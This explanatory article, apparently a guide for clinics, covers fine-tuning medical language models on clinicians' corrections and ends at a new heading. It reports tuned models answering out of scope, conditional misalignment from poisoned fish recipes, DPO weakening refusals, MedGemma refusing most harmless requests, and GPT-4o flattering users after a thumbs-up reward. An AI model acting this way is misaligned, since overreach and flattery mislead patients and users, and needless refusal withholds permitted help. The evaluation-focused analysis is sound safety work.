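Suppose a clinic tests the base model and the tuned model on 200 questions about medicines that its system should pass to a nurse. The base model answers 10 of them and the tuned model answers 34. Six questions are answered by both, which leaves four answered only by the base model and 28 answered only by the tuned model. If tuning had made no difference, those 32 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 tests. The clinic can be confident that tuning made this copy less cautious.

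If both models answered 34 of the 200 questions, tuning would not be the cause, but the system would still be overreaching. If the tuned model answers none of them, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a line with 40 such questions a week would give an unauthorised answer every week or two.

The test also needs questions that the system should answer, to catch a model that refuses too much, so Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one. When the small MedGemma model's prompts included a reminder to behave responsibly, it refused 96% of the harmless instructions, up from 7% without the reminder.

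Fine-tuning can also cause problems that appear only in certain settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of normal recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. They gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but gave some when the conversation was about fish or the sea. A clinic should therefore ask its out-of-scope questions both on their own and within realistic calls, perhaps after the caller has rebooked an appointment.

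Each new tuned copy needs its own test. In the 138-copy study, four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset produced some copies that lost at least 10 points of caution and others that did not. The clinic should also save the base model's replies, because it can't reproduce them once the provider retires that model. The test questions can later be part of a replay set.

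## Turning clinicians' edits into training data

When a nurse corrects a model's reply, the clinic has the text of what the caller said, the model's reply and the nurse's corrected version. Staff in the SSPEC and Therabot trials made such corrections, but neither team describes turning them into training examples. A clinic can use either of two methods to train its model on corrections, and hosted providers sell both.

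### Imitation and preference pairs

In the first method, the clinic adds the caller's words and the corrected reply to its training file as one more conversation, without the model's draft, and runs supervised fine-tuning again. Suppose that in the blood-thinner call, the model's draft says "stop it two days before" and explains why and when to restart. The clinician replaces all of this with "I will ask your nurse to call you". Training makes that sentence more probable after similar questions. It makes the deleted advice less probable only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1.

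The second method keeps both replies as a preference pair, with the clinician's version marked as better. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

*x* is everything that came before the reply, *y⁺* is the corrected reply and *y⁻* is the original one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole reply *y* after *x*, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, an unchanged copy from before this round of training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the clinic or provider chooses. The part in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, which measures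 how far training has moved the model towards the corrected reply and away from the original.

Suppose the reference model gives the original reply a log-probability of −12 and the corrected one −30. These values are low because any exact wording of a whole reply has a tiny probability. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the gap is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Training then raises the corrected reply's log-probability by 6, to −24, and lowers the original's by 14, to −26, so the gap is now 6 + 14 = 20. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(2) = 0.127, and the corrected reply is now about seven times as likely as the original.

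As the gap grows, the pair has less influence on training. At a gap of 20, it changes the weights about a quarter as much as it did at the start. A larger β reduces the pair's influence at a smaller gap, which keeps the model closer to the reference. With β at 0.5, a gap of 4 would already give a loss of 0.127.

The loss measures only change from the reference model, so a clinic can't use it to tell whether the model has stopped giving the old advice. If training had stopped at a gap of 10, the loss would have fallen to 0.313, but the original reply would still be about 3,000 times as likely as the correction.

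The gap can also reach 20 when both replies become less likely, for example if the corrected one falls by 5 and the original by 25. Some of their probability then goes to replies that no clinician has seen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. Using DPO to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

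The effect is strongest when the model represents the two replies in similar ways, so trivial edits, such as a nurse changing "a nurse will call you" to "your nurse will call you", may be the riskiest ones to use as pairs. Razin and colleagues largely solved the problem by leaving out the most similar pairs, but they measured similarity using the model's internal numbers, which customers of a hosted model can't see. A clinic could instead use small wording changes only as examples for the model to imitate.

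Neither imitation nor DPO is always better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, trained a small model on edits to summaries and emails, then measured how much editing its new drafts needed relative to their length, so a lower score is better. For summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.95. When the editor had fixed everything wrong with each training draft, imitation lowered the score to 0.54, while DPO raised it to 1.08. When the editor had fixed only some of the faults, imitation scored 0.93 and DPO 0.83. For emails, DPO did better than imitation with both kinds of editor.

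The paper's theory helps explain why partial edits hurt imitation. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the edited reply, including any faults the editor left in, whereas DPO relies only on the edited reply being better than the draft. A nurse correcting drafts between calls would probably make partial edits too. Summing the two losses worked best on summaries, with scores of 0.21 and 0.36, but did worse than DPO alone on emails. The editors were language models following a list of preferences, so the results may not carry over to nurses.

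### What one edit leaves open

The DPO loss uses the two replies but not the clinician's reason for preferring one. In the blood-thinner pair, the corrected reply passes the question to a nurse, contains no number and is shorter. A model could learn to hand off questions about medicines, to avoid numbers or to write less. All three would lower the loss on this pair, but the clinician meant only the first. A model that had learned to avoid numbers might still tell the next caller to stop her blood thinner "a little while before".

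More edits of the same kind don't help, because they leave the same three explanations open. The clinic needs pairs on which the explanations disagree:

| The caller asks | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What the pair counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether she can take ibuprofen | "I will ask your nurse to call you." | "No, avoid it." | Writing less, or avoiding only numbers |
| to move her appointment | "Tuesday the 14th at 3.15 is free." | "I will ask your nurse to call you." | Avoiding numbers, or handing off everything |
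| whether to stop her blood thinner | "Have you had any unusual bleeding? I will also ask your nurse to call you." | "I will ask your nurse to call you." | Writing less, or handing off without the bleeding question |

Staff corrections are unlikely to supply all of these. A nurse has no reason to correct a good reply about an appointment, so the second pair would exist only if the model had wrongly handed off such a request or somebody had written the pair on purpose.

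Some evidence suggests that a model learns more from pairs of replies that differ less. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise 32,000 of a small model's own answers, and used each revision as the preferred reply. Training on these revisions worked better than training on new answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. They also point out that a pair doesn't show whether the preferred reply is good. If a model usually writes replies worth 9 out of 10, training it to prefer an 8 to a 6 could make it worse.

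This advice seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' warning about similar pairs, but they found that shared wording poorly predicted which pairs cause trouble. A sensible compromise is to keep the topic and tone of the two replies the same and change what the reply does, as in the table.

Labels can help the clinic sort corrections and decide which preference pairs to write. The clinician could mark whether the original reply was out of scope, why it was wrong and how much harm it could have done. If "stop it two days before" is out of scope, the preferred reply should be a hand-off, but if the clinic had authorised such advice and only the number was wrong, the reply should give the right number. The standard loss weights every pair equally, so correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as correcting a dangerous dose. To give serious errors more weight, the clinic can repeat them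 in the training file or leave minor ones out.

The clinic also needs to know whether the model could have produced the corrected reply from the information it had. Suppose the clinician changes "two days" to "three days, because of your kidney results" after reading a chart that the model was not given. The correction is right for this caller, but training on it teaches the model to mention kidney results it doesn't have. SSPEC and CLAIR already made such unsupported claims without any training on corrections.

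Edits like this seem common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits in which clinicians edited notes drafted by a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support.

They then tested the effect on hospital discharge summaries. Because real edits are not public, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to simulate them, then tuned three small open models to imitate the edited summaries. The tuned models covered more of what clinicians had written, but they also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before tuning, the models kept much of the improvement and made up little or no more than the untuned models did. Nurse practitioners compared the tuned and untuned models'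 summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the summaries from models trained on raw edits to be less well supported than the untuned models' in eight cases, and those from models trained on filtered edits to be at least as well supported in nine.

Some unsupported edits reflect local rules that the clinic could instead write down and give to the model, as SSPEC's team did with its site knowledge. In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' *Editing with AI* (2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by editing a model's drafts. Much of their editing adapted general answers to local practice and to what patients expect.

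The nurse practitioners who checked edits for Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, or 18 minutes per judgment. Asking clinicians to label their own corrections as they make them would probably be quicker, since they already know the reason for each one.

### Imitation and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared imitation alone with imitation followed by DPO on four tasks, using two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored one task, sorting patients' messages, both on who should reply (a physician or a medical assistant) and on urgency. The table gives each model's score before tuning, after imitation and after DPO. The first three rows use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

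| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | 300 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Choosing who should reply (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Judging urgency (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| Answering medical exam questions | 4,095 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

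(The paper gives two figures for Mistral's choice of who should reply after imitation.)

Imitation was enough for recognising an infection, a task that followed a fixed rule about symptoms and a urine test. DPO significantly improved both models further on exam questions, summaries and choosing who should reply, but it helped only Llama with judging urgency. An earlier version, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a fifth task, diagnosing the cause of low sodium from three laboratory values. Neither method helped significantly with this, even with 700 training examples. A clinic's corrections to how a model handles numbers may therefore not teach it the underlying rule.

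Choosing who should reply is the task most like a hand-off, since the model has to recognise which questions need a more qualified person. DPO improved performance a lot, to 0.74, while imitation barely helped, but even at 0.74 many messages would go to the wrong person. Savage and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that imitation teaches a model to associate words with answers, while seeing wrong answers too lets it pick up subtler patterns. When there are only two possible answers, marking one as wrong adds no information, so any benefit must come from how DPO uses the wrong answer in training.

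The rejected replies were the wrong category for messages, a random wrong option for exam questions, and an older model's output for summaries. None were drafts that clinicians had corrected. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so part of the gain on summaries could be closer resemblance to GPT-4. The study shows that a few thousand examples can be enough for DPO, although it took two to four times as much computing time as imitation.

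### How much editing a draft saves

In Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues' *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a team at Dartmouth compared models' draft replies to patients' online messages with replies that clinicians had written. A judging model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Sentences with a match count as matches (*M*), those without one as additions (*A*), and whatever remains of the draft as deletions (*D*). The score is

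edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a draft has nine sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences match. Then M = 2, A = 3 and D = 7, so the score is 4/14, or 0.29. Replacing the whole draft would take nine deletions and five additions, or 14 changes. Editing it takes ten, which is 29% fewer.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. The best small model that Seegmiller and colleagues trained scored 0.25. They conclude that such models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26%.

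This overstates the draft's usefulness because it compares editing the draft with deleting all of it, and a clinician without a model has no draft to delete. In the example, she would write five sentences without the draft. With it, she writes three, deletes seven and has to read all nine sentences of the draft. Deleting is quicker than writing, so she may still save time, but the study didn't time anyone or have clinicians edit the drafts. On real messages, no method averaged more than 0.15 across the three small models.

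In the same study, imitating 144,000 real replies from the hospital did not teach the small models to ask about symptoms. On average across the test sets, they asked in 2% of their replies both before and after tuning, while clinicians asked in 36%. Like PreA's tuned copy, the models probably picked up the habits of hurried staff, who seldom ask about symptoms either. In the test set of replies that staff had really sent, only about 5% included such a question. The 36% average also covers replies by paid clinicians, whom the researchers told to write as if they had unlimited time.

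DPO raised the figure to 29%. It also restored advice about what to do if things got worse. Clinicians gave this advice in 22% of replies, the imitating models in 2% and the DPO models in 25%. The pairs came from another language model, not from staff corrections. It took 8,000 drafts and added or removed one kind of content at a time, such as questions about symptoms. A clinic would need contrasting pairs like these to make an edit's meaning clear, and no clinician had to write them. A clinician would still have to check that the added questions were sensible.

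DPO also worsened the models' tendency to coordinate further care more often than clinicians did. Clinicians did this in 45% of replies, for instance by promising to contact the patient once results arrived. The models did it in 69% after imitation and in 83% after DPO. A promise such as "I will ask your nurse to call you" is true only if the system sends the nurse a message.

### Whose correction to follow

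To measure how much clinicians differ, the Dartmouth team had a physician and two nurses answer the same 40 messages. Treating one person's reply as a draft for another's gave an average edit-F1 of 0.24, about the same as the best models scored. So a model that perfectly imitated one of them would still leave the others with a lot of editing.

The clinicians agreed more about what kinds of things to say, with a score of 0.62. The scores for treatment plans (0.07) and for advice on what to do if things got worse (0.06) were much lower. The clinicians mostly agreed about treatment plans, since all three left one out for 93% of the messages, and the low score comes from the few exceptions. But they did disagree about advice in case things got worse, which only one or two of the three included for about half of the messages. Some clinicians told the researchers that such advice burdens patients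 more than it helps them.

If a clinic trains on everyone's corrections together, the result depends on the training method. Suppose 100 corrections concern blood-thinner questions, and the clinician prefers a hand-off in 60 of them and an answer in the other 40. If those are the only two possible replies, the best-fitting model under imitation hands off 60% of the time. With DPO, the loss is lowest when σ(β × gap) = 0.6, where the gap is the increase in the log-odds of a hand-off relative to the reference model. For β = 0.1, the gap is about 4.05, which multiplies the reference model's odds of a hand-off by about 58.

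If the reference model handed off 15% of these questions, the new model would hand off 91%. If the clinicians had split 60 to 40 in favour of answering, it would hand off 0.3%. With β at 0.5, the same two splits would give handoff rates of about 28% and 7%. A real training run may stop before it reaches these values, but a small majority among the corrections can have a large effect.

That majority may not represent the staff. A nurse who corrects every draft contributes far more pairs than a colleague who corrects only dangerous ones, so one person's preferences could decide the outcome. The clinic could limit this by capping the pairs from each person or by asking several clinicians to correct the same sample of replies.

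Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians. This makes sense for drafts that a particular doctor will sign, at least for style, but less sense for a telephone line, where a caller shouldn't get a different answer depending on whose corrections the model learned from. The system's scope in particular is the institution's decision. If a clinic has ruled that the system may not advise on medicines, it should leave out of the training data any correction that replaces a hand-off with such advice, even if the advice is right and most of the nurses would have given it.

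When clinicians disagree about something within scope, the clinic could have a senior clinician decide, or treat the disagreement as a reason to hand off. It could also try to remove edits that reflect only personal preference, but people don't always agree on which those are. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, three experts sorted 25 edits into personal ones and ones any clinician would want, and all three agreed on only 16. Removing the supposedly personal edits also made the output of two of the three models less like the clinicians' summaries, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone.

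### Organised correction in SafeMed-R1

A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory organised clinicians' corrections on a much larger scale. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical model. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed its training data, which consisted of multiple-choice exam questions with written reasoning rather than replies to patients.

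They started with 362,130 items and kept 311,088. Physicians scored the reasoning from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and revised or flagged whatever was wrong. The paper reports that 81% of the retained items needed no edits, 16% were revised and 3% were removed, although removed items can't also have been retained. If the 16% refers to the retained items, the physicians revised about 50,000 of them.

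At least two licensed clinicians approved every item the team kept. Nine in ten of the 160 physicians were residents, and nearly half were in their first or second year. The items needed at least 622,000 approvals in total, or about 90 per physician per working day if the physicians shared them equally, and at that pace some errors surely got through.

To find doubtful items, the team had another model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each question up to five times. It failed all five times on 6.4% of them, and at least two clinicians from an expert panel independently judged each of these. If the experts could not agree, the team removed or rewrote the item. This keeps contradictory examples out of the training data, but removing a disputed question leaves the model being trained with no example of how to handle it. A clinic could instead add an example in which the model hands the question to staff,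 since a machine probably shouldn't answer alone when the clinic's experts disagree.

The team first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to imitate the approved items and separate material on safety and ethics. It then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 deliberately risky questions, including requests for unauthorised diagnoses and prescriptions. Exam accuracy rose from 77.7% to 78.3% after imitation training and to 79.6% after reinforcement learning. Scores for medical safety and ethics rose much more, from 65.3 to 78.7 and then 81.3 for safety, and from 64.7 to 80.0 and then 80.7 for ethics.

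Most of the improvement in safety and ethics therefore came with imitation training, but this doesn't show that the physicians' edits caused it. The separate safety and ethics material covered the same nine safety topics and eleven ethics topics as the tests, which probably explains much of the rise. Ding and colleagues didn't train a version on the unedited items for comparison. They also don't describe using the revised items as preference pairs, although the project saved the edit histories, which could have provided about 50,000 pairs.

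If unwanted patterns appear in the model's output, the team can also search the saved records for the items that caused them. Each item is saved with its scores, edits and any panel decisions, so the team can see how it passed review. A clinic that saves only the final wording of its corrections can't do this.

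## When corrections mislead: missed errors, retraining loops and GPT-4o

A clinic that trains on staff corrections relies on its clinicians to correct wrong replies, but in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, most did not. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, four of which contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

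At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became complacent because most of the drafts were fine. In a real service, errors would probably be rarer than four in 18, which could make reviewers even less watchful. But doctors may take less care in an exercise than with their own patients. The exact rates are also uncertain because the study had only 20 doctors and four errors.

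Clinicians seem to resist wrong advice better when they have to give an answer of their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise theirs. Their revisions crossed the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes, about 7% of all assessments, were from right to wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its mistake in only 12 of them. Pathologists answer a narrow question that they would have to answer anyway. A clinic's reviewers do something closer to checking a fluent draft, which requires a doctor to notice that something is missing.

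Training the reviewers may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult GPT-4o advice containing deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was error-free.

### What an unedited reply can tell a clinic

The simulation shows what would happen if a clinic counted "sent without changes" as approval, although it did not involve training a model. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies and 50 contain a serious error. Clinicians send 40% of the faulty drafts unchanged, as in the simulation, and 60% of the sound ones. The clinic then has 590 "approved" replies, of which 20 are faulty. Review has lowered the error rate by only about a third, from 5% to 3.4%. The remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to overlook, and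 training on these replies would make those errors more likely.

Edited replies have the same weakness. Since at least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. If a doctor makes the greeting friendlier but overlooks the blood clot, a model trained to imitate the edited reply learns to overlook the clot too. With DPO, the draft and the edited reply both contain the error, so the model learns only to prefer the friendlier greeting.

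Clinicians may also send a mediocre draft unedited because they expect editing to be slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), an article about Seegmiller and colleagues' work, reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

Staff may also ignore a draft without rejecting it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts they got. But the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. A clinic that treated each unused draft as a bad example would train mostly on messages that needed no reply.

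To check whether unedited replies are good, the clinic can have a random sample of them reviewed blind. It mixes them with replies that staff wrote themselves, removes any sign of who wrote each one, and gives them to a clinician who did not handle the original messages. This clinician could easily miss the same errors, so she should read the patient's message first and note what a good reply must contain. If she has written "possible clot, needs to be seen today", she is much more likely to notice when the reply leaves that out.

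The clinic can measure how much its ordinary reviewers miss by planting errors. Suppose it adds 40 drafts with planted errors to a month's work and reviewers catch 14, or 35%. In the same month they correct 21 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 21 / 0.35 = 60 of them, and about 39 got through. The software has to stop every planted error before it reaches a patient, and the clinic has to keep the planted drafts out of the training file.

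Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But a green light on a wrong answer could make a reviewer read less carefully, so a clinic that uses such lights should give some of its planted errors a green light.

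### Errors that return through retraining

An accepted error does more damage if the clinic trains the next model on it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. These models are much simpler than language models and output a yes or no instead of a reply, but the retraining loop is easy to see in them.

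Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the hospital's records. When the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model learns to predict death for similar patients and produces more false alarms.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with the records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model falsely predicted a death, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death with a set probability, which represented the doctors' trust in the model. It then retrained the model before the next batch of patients. With complete trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flags) kept rising, while with lower trust it rose much more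 slowly.

Models trained on small datasets were especially vulnerable. In one experiment, models trained on 100 patients began with a false positive rate of 5%. By the time a statistical test detected the loop, after 40 new patients, the rate had reached 25%. Models that began at 20% reached 46% after 30 new patients. Models trained on 1,000 patients were still close to their original rates when the test detected the loop.

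AUC, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and in one of the simulations it stayed steady while false alarms multiplied. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its cutoff between predicting death and predicting survival was in the wrong place.

When the labels were clean, models updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never changed. With the feedback loop, the unchanged model did better. If a clinic never retrains its model, the model becomes outdated as drugs and protocols change, but retraining it on contaminated records can be worse.

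### A worked example with accepted errors

The same loop can be worked out for a clinic's reply-drafting model. Let *e* be the share of calls for which the current model drafts a wrong reply, and *a* the share of wrong drafts that clinicians accept. They correct the rest. The next training file then has a wrong reply for *a* × *e* of its calls. Assume that the new model reproduces all of these errors, and also gets a share *g* of the other calls wrong, because no model learns perfectly even from faultless examples. Its error rate is

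e_next = a·e + g·(1 − a·e)

Suppose *g* is 10% and the first model was trained on faultless examples, so it also starts at 10%. The table shows what happens when the clinic retrains only on each round's reviewed drafts.

| Wrong drafts accepted | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
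| Two thirds | 10.0% | 16.0% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| All | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 100% |

If staff accept two thirds of the errors, about the share that doctors missed in the simulation, the error rate more than doubles in four rounds and then levels off. It keeps rising only if nobody corrects anything.

The clinic would probably not notice, because if it tests each new model on held-back calls from the same round, the accepted errors count as right answers there too. In the middle row, the measured error rate falls from 10% to 8.5% over the four rounds, while the true rate rises to 23.1%.

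The example pessimistically assumes that the model reproduces every accepted error. The model would learn a habit such as never asking about bleeding, but it may not learn one-off slips. The example also assumes that the clinic discards its older data. If faultless replies from the original file made up half of every new training file, the error rate in the middle row would level off at about 14% instead of 25%.

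Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, also found that keeping older data helps. Frequent small updates did significantly more damage than occasional large ones when the training data was a moving window that dropped the oldest records, but no more damage when each update used everything collected so far. Larger networks deteriorated faster because they are better at fitting wrong labels, and standard methods for limiting overfitting slowed the deterioration.

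In another of their results, a model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors were kept out of the records, held up better than a model with a 10% rate and no such protection. Both models added the same number of errors to the records at the first update, but the first model's were a random half of its errors, so correct labels remained for every kind of case. The result is less encouraging for real reviewers, who don't miss errors at random. Most of the doctors in the 2025 simulation missed the same errors, so the clinic's records might contain hardly any correct examples of some situations.

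### Breaking the loop

Software is poor at finding the contaminated labels afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three methods, and on one of their two test datasets none did better than chance. In both papers, simply dropping every case the model had flagged worked best among the practical options. The equivalent for a clinic is to exclude from the training file every reply that its model drafted and staff sent unedited. That would leave staff-written replies and corrections, with few examples of the model doing well. The clinic should therefore keep enough of its original examples to show what a normal good reply looks like.

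A better source of labels is someone who hasn't seen the model's answer. Adam and colleagues recommend recording a clinician's opinion before and immediately after she sees the prediction, for a random selection of patients, since doing it for everyone would disrupt the work. On a telephone line, the software could withhold the draft on one call in 50 and let the nurse reply unaided. Comparing her unaided replies with the hidden drafts would show how often the model is wrong, and comparing them with her replies on ordinary calls would show how much the drafts influence her.

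*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) studied CHARTwatch, a deployed model that warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. The contamination there works in the opposite direction, because when staff respond to a correct alert and prevent the deterioration, the records make the alert look like a false alarm. Using surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts, the researchers estimated by simulation that this would lower AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. So the loop can be slow in practice, at least when staff are careful and effective interventions are fairly rare.

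A clinic could make the same mistake with hand-offs. If the model passes a question about chest pain to a nurse, who calls back promptly and finds that the patient is fine, somebody may record the hand-off as unnecessary. Training on that record would teach the model to pass on fewer such calls.

### Language models trained on their own text

Later work shows how bad the loop can get with language models. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real clinical text, had it write new text, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that text. They repeated this for four generations, and no clinician corrected anything in between, so the experiment corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

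In radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Another model wrote reports from real chest X-rays, with each generation trained on the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the reports got worse because they omitted real findings.

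Two physicians edited discharge summaries from each generation until they were fit to use. They had to rewrite 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% in the next generation and 88% on average in the two after that. A clinic with attentive reviewers would at least notice the rising edits, but automatic measures might not reveal the problem. On eye clinic notes, the vocabulary tripled over the generations, which looks like an improvement, while terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

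Mixing real text into each generation slowed the decline, but generating more synthetic text did not help. When real reports made up a quarter of the mix, the model kept a vocabulary of 43 words, or 93 when the researchers also filtered the synthetic reports for quality. These figures for text are less reassuring than the abstract by He and colleagues, which presents real data plus filtering as an effective safeguard.

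These models were small, one of them from 2019, and few clinics would train on machine-written text alone. No published experiment seems to have had clinicians correct a language model between rounds of retraining. But a clinic can create a mild version of this loop by accident. If the model has been answering calls for a year, the newest recordings contain its replies, and a script that exports "our side of the conversation" will put them in the training file as examples of good practice. The clinic should record who wrote each reply from the first day, because nobody can reliably work it out later.

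### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The clearest case of feedback making a deployed language model worse is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The users were members of the public, not clinicians, and the case did not involve call transcripts.

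OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's earlier and shorter account, blames the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

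An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can have a large effect. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, because some users dislike it. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest reply has the higher combined score as long as *w* is below one third. At 0.3 it scores 0.71 against 0.69, and at 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. When *w* is above one third, training pushes the model towards flattery whenever it faces this choice, even though nobody decided that flattery was good and the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal. This would also fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial separately. But OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment, and neither account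 reports an experiment that removed the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

The update passed its automated tests and did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it before the full release. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the test rewarded some of the same behaviour as the training. None of the company's release checks tested specifically for flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

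OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version of GPT-4o. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A clinic can go back to its previous tuned model only if it has kept that model and the provider still runs it. A clinic also has far fewer users to notice a problem than ChatGPT, which had 500 million a week, so it is more important for a clinic to monitor live calls.

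OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the figures are good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and adding tests for flattery. For a clinic, this would mean an experienced nurse who finds a new version "off" can hold it back until someone finds out why. The clinic should also judge a new version by something other than the approval rate it was trained on, such as the blind re-reviews.

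### Feedback from clinicians instead of users

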